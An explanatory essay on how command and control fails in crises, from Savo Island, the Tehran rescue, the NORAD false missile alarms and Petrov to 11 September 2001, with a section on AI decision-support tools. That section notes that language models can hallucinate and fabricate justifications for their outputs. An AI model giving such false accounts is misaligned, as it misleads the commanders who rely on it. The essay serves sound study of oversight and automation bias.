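# How human-AI command and control fails in a crisis

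## What command and control is, and the common ways it fails

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and communications a commander uses to direct forces. Authority and orders pass down a line of people called the chain of command, which in an army typically runs from division to brigade to battalion to company. Reports about the enemy, the weather and the commander's own units travel up it. Fire services, police forces and disaster agencies have similar arrangements, and researchers have learned about C2 failures from them as well as from wars. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence at several points in the chain to summarise reports, suggest targets and draft plans.

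Writers disagree about what "command and control" covers. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as the exercise of authority by a properly designated commander over assigned forces. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) define it by its functions rather than by who performs them, and say those functions need neither a hierarchy nor one individual in charge. The difference matters when software does some of the work. Alberts and Hayes's definition doesn't rule out a program performing one of the functions, while under the Army's definition a program can only help, since the authority belongs to the commander.

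Commanders of large units cannot read every report or write every order, so a staff of officers and analysts gathers information, prepares options and writes the orders. In *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older U.S. Army manual, the staff first analyses the mission it has been given. It then develops several courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission, and tests and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. During planning, the staff also sends units short warning orders so that they can start preparing before the plan is complete.

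All this takes time, and in a crisis the commander may have minutes. Reports contradict one another because several people saw different parts of the same event, or saw the same part and counted it twice. Enemy fire, jamming or overload cuts some of the communication links. The person whose approval everyone needs may be asleep, travelling or dead. These problems make each other worse, because a broken link leaves contradictory reports unresolved, and a deputy who is unsure of being in charge will tend to wait for clarity before acting.

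### One report on its way through a headquarters

In an invented case, a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers holds one bank of a river at night. At 02:10 a drone with a thermal camera films eight vehicles on the far side, heading for a bridge.

The report can fail at this point. If jamming has cut the video link, the drone stores the footage and the analysts get it when the drone lands two hours later. If the link holds, an analyst has perhaps a minute to decide what the pale shapes are, and types "eight vehicles, possibly military, moving towards the bridge". One wrong digit in the map reference would put them five kilometres away. A tired analyst might judge the shapes unimportant and type nothing.

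The message joins a queue in the intelligence section of the brigade staff. An officer opens it at 02:31, next to a report of six trucks on the same road from a neighbouring division's patrol. They may be the same trucks, but the brigade cannot ask the patrol because it has no access to the patrol's radio network. The officer writes one line for the commander: about fourteen enemy vehicles approaching the bridge. That line counts one column twice and leaves out the word "possibly".

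The commander is driving back from a meeting, and the deputy holds off deciding. At 02:55 the commander hears the line and three courses of action: destroy the bridge, send a company to block it, or keep watching. The commander sends the company. The order passes through a battalion headquarters, which adds instructions, and reaches the company at 03:20, after the vehicles have crossed. Or the order never arrives, because the company has moved behind a hill and nobody at brigade notices that no acknowledgement came.

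Suppose it does arrive in time, and the company commander can see from the roadside that the vehicles are buses full of civilians. That news then has to travel all the way back. Nobody along the way was grossly careless, but the commander lacked provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or machines did to it on the way. With that record, the commander could have seen that "fourteen enemy vehicles" was based on a minute of film and one patrol's count.

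Armies have long used mission command to cope with slow communication. A commander gives subordinates the purpose of an operation and lets them choose the means, so that they can act when cut off. The U.S. Army traces the idea to Prussian reformers who saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and its 1905 regulations warned against detailed instructions where the situation might change before an order arrived. A company commander who knows that the purpose is to keep enemy troops off the near bank will let the buses through. Pre-delegation is more specific, because a superior grants authority in advance to take a particular action under stated conditions without a further order, such as firing back at any aircraft that attacks.

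Both still depend on communication. *Mission Success* (Vassiliou, 2016), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, compares three German offensives conducted under the same tradition of delegation. In 1870–71, the largest battles had about 100,000 men on each side, the war lasted ten months, and commanders could keep their independent-minded subordinates in step. In 1914, about a million men on each side converged on the Marne within a month, with primitive electronic communications, and coordination became unmanageable. By 1940, the armies were larger again, but communications had improved and delegation worked. The campaigns also differed in weapons and in the defences they faced, so the comparison can't establish that communication caused the different outcomes, but it does suggest that commanders who delegate still need to communicate.

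### Could not talk, did not talk

Marius Vassiliou and David Alberts examined 20 failures of command and control since the First World War, in military operations, terrorist attacks and disasters. In *The Mission Value Pyramid* (2018), they summarize these failures as cases in which people either could not talk to each other or did not.

People could not talk when an attack or a storm had destroyed the equipment, terrain or distance got in the way, or an enemy jammed the signal. Their own side also caused failures, through problems such as incompatible radios, too little equipment or bandwidth, and security rules. Security rules are easy to overlook as a cause because they keep operators off radios that work.

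In some failures, a communication link existed but nobody used it. Some people lacked the will or any incentive to share. Others did not know what information they needed, had no suitable tools, or distrusted the person or institution at the other end. Vassiliou and Alberts find that many of these failures involved an organisation poorly suited to its task, which caused some of them and made others worse. For example, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, police and National Guard troops both worked at the Louisiana Superdome, a stadium full of evacuees, and each said the other was supposed to lead.

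The missing information is often short enough to fit on a slip of paper. *The Quest for Key Information* (Alberts and Vassiliou, 2015) describes how the general in charge of the military response to Katrina told the National Guard to cancel the federal emergency agency's plan for evacuating the Superdome but did not tell the agency, which delayed the evacuation by at least a day. In Oslo in 2011, a citizen gave police a description of the likely bomber and a licence number. This information took two hours to reach the right people, and by then the same man had begun shooting on the island of Utøya. More bandwidth or a faster way of reading thousands of documents would not have helped in either case.

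The taxonomy is based only on failures, so it cannot show how often organisations with the same faults still succeed. It also works best when information is missing. A warning that people receive but do not believe fits poorly in either group, and the battle of Savo Island had both disbelieved and missing warnings.

On the night of 8–9 August 1942, a Japanese squadron surprised the Allied cruisers guarding the landings on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands. *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942* (Quantock, 2002) reports that the squadron destroyed four heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 American and Australian sailors in about 37 minutes.

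An Allied submarine, an American bomber and two Australian bombers had all sighted the squadron approaching, but they belonged to the neighbouring command under General Douglas MacArthur, and none of the crews knew a landing was under way. According to *H-009-1*, a U.S. Navy history of the battle (Cox, 2017), reports took over ten hours on average to pass from one command to the other, if they arrived at all. The one that reached Admiral Turner, commander of the landing force, around sunset mentioned two "seaplane tenders or patrol boats", which alarmed nobody. Turner had also asked for an air search of the approaches, but bad weather stopped it. No one told him, so he had no reason to distrust the lack of sightings.

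Then Turner called a conference. Rear Admiral Victor Crutchley, who commanded the screen of cruisers, went in his flagship, decided afterwards not to sail back in the dark, and told no one. Vassiliou points out that Captain Frederick Riefkohl, the second in command, did not know he now commanded the whole screen. When the shooting began, the destroyer *Patterson* broadcast a warning by voice radio, but many ships missed it because routine traffic had clogged the channel for most of the night. The captain of the cruiser *Chicago* warned nobody. On the cruiser *Astoria*, a radar operator detected the approaching ships and reported them, but the officer of the deck insisted that the echoes came from the island.

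Quantock finds poorly defined command relationships throughout the disaster. Turner blamed over-confidence and a "fatal lethargy of mind", and the crews were worn out after almost 48 hours at battle stations. The evidence supports both explanations. A clearer boundary between the two commands might have saved most of those ten hours, but it would not have helped an officer who had the right information and rejected it.

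In the American attempt to free hostages in Tehran in April 1980, the obstacle was mainly secrecy. Eight helicopters left the carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. They were to meet transport aircraft carrying the rescue force there. The plan required at least six working helicopters to continue, but only five were fit to do so, and the commanders called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit one of the transport aircraft, and eight men died.

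The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), by six senior officers who had no part in the operation, reconstructs it in detail. The helicopters flew in complete radio silence, and their pilots took silence to mean that all was well. Then they flew into clouds of suspended dust and lost sight of one another. After that, silence could mean that the others had gone on or that they had turned back, and the leader could not work out which. Helicopter 5, with several instruments dead, turned back for the carrier when it was 25 minutes from the edge of the dust and about 55 minutes from Desert One, where the weather was clear. The crew of the lead transport aircraft knew about the clear weather, but the pilot of Helicopter 5 did not. He later told the investigators that he would probably have continued if he had known.

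Even the dust could have been expected, since the plan's weather annex listed how often it occurred by place and month. But to protect secrecy, the planners had kept the forecasters away from the aircrews and sent weather information through an intelligence officer. The pilots said no one had told them about the dust. Vassiliou and Alberts add that, on the ground, the soldiers guarding the site had radios that could not reach the rescue force or the Air Force crews. Some helicopter pilots did not recognise the authority of the people giving them orders.

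Communication was only part of the problem. The investigators said helicopter breakdowns and poor visibility directly caused the abort, and thought better control at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. They considered secrecy essential, but objected that coded messages to the helicopters would probably not have given the mission away, and that one more working helicopter would have let it proceed.

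### Where AI enters the path

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to summarise information, rank targets or recommend actions for the people who make decisions. Newer ones may include a large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots, which is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents.

In the invented brigade, such software could pick out the vehicles in the drone's film and fuse the sources, working out that the film and the patrol's report describe the same column. It could rank the sighting above two hundred duller messages, plan the company's route to the bridge and draft the order. Each step would shorten a wait that made the brigade miss its chance, but would also add a point at which the word "possibly" could be lost. A summary can leave out the doubt, a fusion program can mistake two columns for one, and a ranking can place the report too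 low for anyone to read it. A language model can also hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can fabricate justifications too, which makes asking them for reasons a weaker check.

This kind of failure doesn't fit easily into either of Vassiliou and Alberts's two groups, because everyone may have passed on everything they had and the content still changed along the way. Much then depends on whether anyone checks the summary against the original information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking it against other evidence. The pilots who trusted a quiet radio in 1980 made a similar mistake with no AI involved.

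These tools are no longer experimental. The Maven Smart System, a U.S. military targeting and data platform from Palantir, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a move towards widespread operational use, most recently in Iran. GenAI.mil, a Defense Department website, gives the department's staff commercial language models for everyday work, including the summaries and drafts that a headquarters relies on.

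Most of this is advice rather than authority to act. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. They choose one and ask for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a quicker option with a larger blast radius, and an officer decides whether to accept it. The officer has all the authority, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has by then shaped the choice. Human staff also shape choices, since commanders have always chosen among options that other people prepared. Their stronger argument is that the software's recommendations come faster than people under time pressure can verify them.

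Some systems can also start an action themselves. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. The two can look much alike on a quiet day with an officer at the screen, but if the officer leaves or the link fails, the first stops and the second carries on.

Stopping is not always safe either, so a headquarters also needs graceful degradation, the ability to keep working at reduced capacity when parts of it fail. This ability depends partly on organisation and practice. In experiments that Vassiliou cites, groups that shared information widely coped better with broken links, though they exchanged far more messages. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect officers who repeatedly defer to software to lose some of their ability to make complex assessments without it. If that happened, backups such as a spare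 radio and a paper map would be of little use to them.

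## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have even less time to check a report than the invented brigade had. In 1979, a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast only a few minutes. At four in the morning on 3 October that year, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to say a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The object was a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

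NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was responsible for missile warning. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers processed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

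*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes three levels of conference for doubtful readings. Duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979, the posts held 78 display conferences about possible threats and 1,544 routine ones, so explaining away odd readings was ordinary work. There were only four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, and NORAD's own computers caused two of them.

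### A test attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. According to the General Accounting Office audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running to test the computers and crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

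The false attack looked convincing because its designers had meant it to. The fullest early account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, though, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing.

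Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment, so the two figures may measure different intervals. Either interval would have taken up most or all of the time Odom thought he had in October.

Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, with neither the president nor the defense secretary aboard. Accounts of how the nuclear forces responded conflict. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered them to a higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile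 forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event but had reason to reassure the president. Crews may also have prepared when they heard the warning, without a formal order.

The best-known story about these alarms is equally uncertain. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 1980.

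NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre outside the mountain. Before the centre was ready, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days in March 1980, once because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that no forces reacted either time. The organisers of the test with the misplaced switch had warned every user 72 hours in advance and kept a voice line open, so everyone quickly knew what had happened.

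### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff could see no missiles. In less than two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Brown's timeline for Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), then lists 2,020 land-based missiles on SAC's display six minutes after the first warning. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

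The fault was in a part of the system that only carried messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message so they could tell whether their lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so the people with the best view of the sensor data could not see the warning that had alarmed the other posts.

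Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts disbelieved the numbers within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different attacks on their screens. The last two clues existed only because the chip's errors were random. If the chip had written the same plausible number on every screen, the officers would have had only the sensors to check against, much as they did in November.

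The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also started preparations to launch Pacific Command's airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a missile from the Soviet Union would have needed to arrive.

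NORAD added software to catch any repeat. On 6 June, NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false numbers returned. The software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer. Its later repairs included programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, a screen showing what the other posts were receiving, and a line test that contained no missile counts. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Its new rules required the officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

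That comparison was possible because the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD, and the faulty chip affected only the route through NORAD. The radars that tracked land-based missiles, however, sent their data only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 of those missiles, its officers could check the satellite data themselves but had to rely on NORAD for the radar data.

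Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's mistake. But they questioned whether controllers hunting for the source of stray data would have recognised a real attack that followed it. In 1985, GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He and the senators may both be right, because they were judging what happened in June and he was considering more dangerous circumstances.

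### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983, monitoring the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. According to RFE/RL, the alarm sounded shortly after midnight and his screen turned bright red. The system reported one American missile and then four more. Relations with the United States were very tense. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

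Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites to give a false warning. In the American alarms, by contrast, the satellites had been right and the computers wrong, a difference that PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also points out. An officer therefore could not have relied on a simple rule such as "believe the satellites".

Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm. His reasons are known mainly from interviews he gave years later, and no public record of who spoke to whom is as detailed as the American records. Shipler (2022) quotes his remark to a *Washington Post* reporter that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing, as *Physics Today* notes. But the radars would not have picked up real missiles until some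 minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at only about 50-50.

People often cite Petrov as proof of the value of a human in the loop. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they call for human control of nuclear weapons, a principle that the United States and China endorsed in 2024. His case shows that a person can reject a machine's warning for reasons that nobody had programmed into the machine, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in his position would have done the same.

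Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed so few missiles. He would have lost that reason if the clouds had produced 200 false launches, as NORAD's test scenario did. He also distrusted the satellites, and an officer with more faith in them would have had less reason to doubt the warning. An officer who followed orders more strictly would have passed it on. Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that nobody "would have said a word against it" if he had done so. Requiring a person at the console did not in itself give that person a reason to doubt the warning.

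Whether Petrov saved the world also depends on whether his superiors would have believed the warning and decided to launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from several sources. However, Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, points out that such short deadlines make the procedures for assessing a warning almost automatic, leaving little or no time to recognise a mistake. If the officer on duty had reported an attack, a mistake would have been even harder to recognise.

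It is less clear what Soviet engineers repaired. In 2022, Podvig told Shipler that Russia's newer Tundra satellites appeared able to look down and detect a launch against the Earth, but the physicist Theodore Postol disagreed about the state of the technology.

### Independent and shared errors

A second source is a good check only if it tends to go wrong at different times from the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite system and a radar network each wrongly report an attack in 1 check out of 100. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, both will be wrong in 1 check out of 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

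Now suppose half of each source's errors come from a fault they share, such as a bad chip on a line that carries both. That fault makes both sources err together in 0.005 of checks. Their other errors are independent and coincide in only 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of checks. The total is 0.005025, or about 1 in 200. Each source is as reliable as before, but they now raise a false alarm together 50 times as often. An officer who sees two screens agree cannot tell whether their sources are independent or share a fault.

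Agreement between the two sources is even less convincing because real attacks are rare. If there were one real attack in a million checks, and both sources always detected it, the independent pair would produce about 100 joint false alarms for every real attack, and the pair with the shared fault would produce about 5,000.

An AI system that reads both sources and writes a single summary can bring back a shared fault even when the sources have none. Suppose the sources are fully independent, but in 1 check out of 100 the AI wrongly reports a confirmed attack because it misreads a feed or hallucinates. An officer who sees only the summary will get a false alarm about once in 99 checks, slightly more often than with a single source. Even an AI that made this mistake once in 10,000 checks would double the false alarms from the independent pair, to about 1 in 5,000 checks. Asking the same model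 for a second summary may not help much, since it could well repeat the mistake.

There is still a good case for using software to compare sources, because it is faster than a tired officer, and NORAD's own repairs relied on programs that checked messages automatically. The risk comes from letting the software's summary replace the sensor feeds. If officers can still see the sensor data, and do look at it, an AI's mistake will show up as a disagreement, as the faulty chip's did. Without that data, the mistake may be harder to spot than the chip's, because a language model can send every headquarters the same plausible but false account, whereas the chip sent each one different nonsense. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to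 be confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

### When a warning arrives before anyone understands it

Dennis Phua argues in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that even an accurate warning could cause trouble if leaders act on it before they know what it means. AI can flag unusual military activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to judge an opponent's intentions and consult allies. They need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation, so they tend to take the precaution first. The opponent may respond if it mistakes the precaution for preparation to attack, and the leaders then have to interpret that response too. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, similarly fears that leaders will feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation.

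The American alarms give this argument some support. Days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message expressing concern, though Brezhnev may have learned of the alarm only from the newspapers. In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. One official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

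Phua acknowledges that these old cases cannot show that AI will cause similar crises, and faster warning could also help. Because the missile's flight time sets the deadline, a warning that comes a minute earlier gives people another minute to work out what it means, as long as nobody uses that minute to act sooner. Phua proposes keeping the warning fast and asking four questions before responding: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 does fairly well on these questions, because the crews could shut them down again. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent, given how few minutes the aircraft would have had to escape. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, which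 is harder to defend.

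## The air defence of the United States on 11 September 2001

NORAD, the command behind the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, also defended North America against hostile aircraft. Its planners assumed these would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them. On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners inside the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Almost 3,000 people died. American fighter jets did not intercept any of the airliners.

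The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of its 2004 report, reconstructs the response from tapes, radar data and interviews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NORAD had to work together. The FAA ran air traffic control through 22 regional centres, a national command centre in Herndon, Virginia, and a headquarters in Washington. NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector, in upstate New York, controlled the fighters and had four on alert, two at Otis in Massachusetts and two at Langley in Virginia.

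### A protocol for a different kind of hijacking

Under the hijack protocol, a pilot with a hijacker aboard would alert air traffic control by radio or by setting the transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, to code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon for an escort, and the center would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. The order would then go down NORAD's chain of command to the sector. The fighters were to follow five miles behind the airliner, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue in an emergency.

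This procedure could work only if the aircraft stayed visible, the requests had time to go up and down two hierarchies, and the hijackers wanted to live. All of that was true in 1993, when a man forced a Lufthansa airliner to fly from Europe to New York with its own pilot at the controls. Colonel Robert Marr, who worked at the sector in 1993 and commanded it in 2001, recalled that the military still needed more than six hours to get a fighter behind the airliner (Jones 2011, *The First 109 Minutes*, an official Air Force history). The hijackers of American Airlines Flight 11 reached the North Tower about 32 minutes after they attacked the crew.

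The hijackers quickly killed or disabled the pilots, so nobody sent the hijack code. On three of the aircraft they also switched off the transponder, which left controllers with only a plain radar echo that their screens did not usually show. Jones points out that FAA courses had taught controllers to expect the pilot to confirm a hijacking. If an aircraft lost its radio and transponder together, controllers would normally suspect a catastrophic equipment failure or a crash.

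### How much notice the sector had

The times below come mainly from Jones's comparison of the four flights.

| Flight | FAA believed it was in trouble | Sector heard | Crash | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | Just under 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53–8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 | 11 seconds |
| American 77 | 8:56–9:00 | 9:34, as "lost" | 9:37 | Under 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 9:28–9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

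The sector got nine minutes' warning of American 11 because staff at the FAA's Boston Center broke the rules, skipping their own headquarters and telephoning around until they reached the sector. The technician who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise", because the sector had an exercise planned that morning. Marr asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch the Otis fighters, and Arnold told him to go ahead and get the clearances later. Other informal calls from Boston had already reached Otis, so the pilots were suiting up before the sector called them to their aircraft. Even so, the fighters took off six minutes after American 11 crashed.

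In New York, one controller was responsible for American 11 and United 175, and was searching for American 11 when United 175 changed its transponder code. At about 8:55, a manager tried to report a second hijacking to the FAA's regional managers, who were busy discussing a hijacking and refused to be disturbed.

The Indianapolis controller handling American 77 had heard nothing about New York and thought the aircraft had crashed. FAA radar was tracking it, but the software did not display it for eight minutes. When it reappeared, the controllers were looking west along the planned route, but it was flying east. It flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. The air defence sector learned that it was missing only by chance, when its staff rang the FAA's Washington Center about a different aircraft.

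### The aircraft that had already crashed

That other aircraft was American 11. At 9:21, 35 minutes after it hit the North Tower, Boston Center told the sector that it was still flying and was heading for Washington. Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the sector's operations floor, ordered the Langley fighters to take off and get between it and the capital. They flew east over the ocean instead. Their order did not give the target's location or distance, and the base's standard departure plan was to fly east. The lead pilot and a local controller wrongly assumed that this plan replaced the order. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

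The Commission could not find the source of the false report. Miles Kara, one of its investigators, later re-examined the tapes, and his *AA11; a Different Perspective* identifies a conference call run by an FAA regional office as one likely source. Controllers had last confirmed American 11 at 29,000 feet, which made it hard to connect the flight with a fire in a building. To help the search, they had also entered a second track, American 11A, without removing the original flight plan, so the system listed two aircraft.

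Kara explains in *The Ghosts of 9-11* that FAA headquarters, the Herndon centre and the airlines had screens showing the state of flight plans, while the air-defence sector watched radar in near real time. At 8:53, Herndon told two control centres that American 11 had hit the World Trade Center. At 9:28, Herndon asked one of them whether American 11 was in its area, because Herndon's screen showed the flight there. Kara recalls watching a replay that showed the flight landing in Los Angeles.

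Repetition then made the report look better supported. On a Pentagon conference call, the officer in charge announced that American 11 was airborne. NORAD confirmed it, but was only relaying what the FAA had said, so its confirmation added no evidence.

Confusion over American 11 also led to an error in the official history. NORAD officials told the Commission in 2003 that the sector had learned of American 77's hijacking at 9:24, which would have given it about 14 minutes' notice. They had relied on a log entry, but the tail number in it belonged to American 11, and nobody had checked the entry against the tapes.

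### Three conference calls

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30. Until at least 10:00, none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. A Pentagon officer listened to the FAA's call only now and then, because it seemed to offer little of value. The heads of the FAA joined the White House's video conference, but for the first hour nobody managing the crisis at the Defense Department did. On the Pentagon's own call, the officer in charge asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because the FAA wasn't connected. Faulty equipment and missing secure phone numbers kept operators from connecting it until 10:17, and the FAA representative who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

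Vassiliou classes the attacks as a case in which people could not talk, because the FAA's and NORAD's systems were not interoperable. This fits the Pentagon's call much better than it fits United 93. FAA headquarters knew about that hijacking by 9:34, 29 minutes before the crash. At about 9:36, Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to ring a nearby military base itself. The Herndon centre replied that people much higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49, Herndon asked headquarters whether to request fighters and was told that everybody had "just left the room". Nobody at headquarters ever asked the military for help with United 93 or told it what the FAA knew, although Boston had reached the sector with an ordinary telephone call an hour earlier.

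### The order to shoot

Before 11 September, officials understood that only the president or the Secretary of Defense could order an airliner shot down. Nobody had delegated that authority in advance for an attack like this one.

Vice President Dick Cheney reached the conference room of the White House shelter at about 9:58. He and President George W. Bush, who was aboard Air Force One, both told the 9/11 Commission that they had discussed the fighters' instructions by telephone and that Bush had authorised shooting down hijacked aircraft. Cheney remembered calling Bush just after entering the room. The Commission found no written record of that call, and people taking notes nearby did not record one at that point, though the records are incomplete.

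Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that an aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it, which Cheney gave. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was tracking it through the FAA, probably from a display of its projected path. A White House official suggested checking with the president, who confirmed the authority in a call with Cheney at 10:18.

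Meanwhile, an officer at the White House told the Pentagon's conference that fighters could engage inbound aircraft if they could verify that the aircraft were hijacked. The Commission could not establish exactly how the order then passed through NORAD. At 10:31, Arnold had his staff send it by instant message, which was how the sector learned of it. The message allowed fighters to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond, whereas the White House officer had required them to verify a hijacking.

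The sector did not pass the order on to the pilots. On the tape, one person reads it out and others answer that the director of operations is saying no. Marr later said he had not known the order's ramifications. Nasypany and the senior weapons director said they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. About 20 minutes earlier, Nasypany had explicitly told the Langley pilots that they had no clearance to shoot, and their only instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Yet at 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

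Some pilots received a usable version of the message half an hour later. Kara's *Rules of Engagement* describes a sector officer telling fighter pilots from Syracuse, New York, at about 11:06 that they could engage an aircraft if it ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it and kept heading for a major city in a threatening manner. The earlier message had left the pilots to work out those steps themselves.

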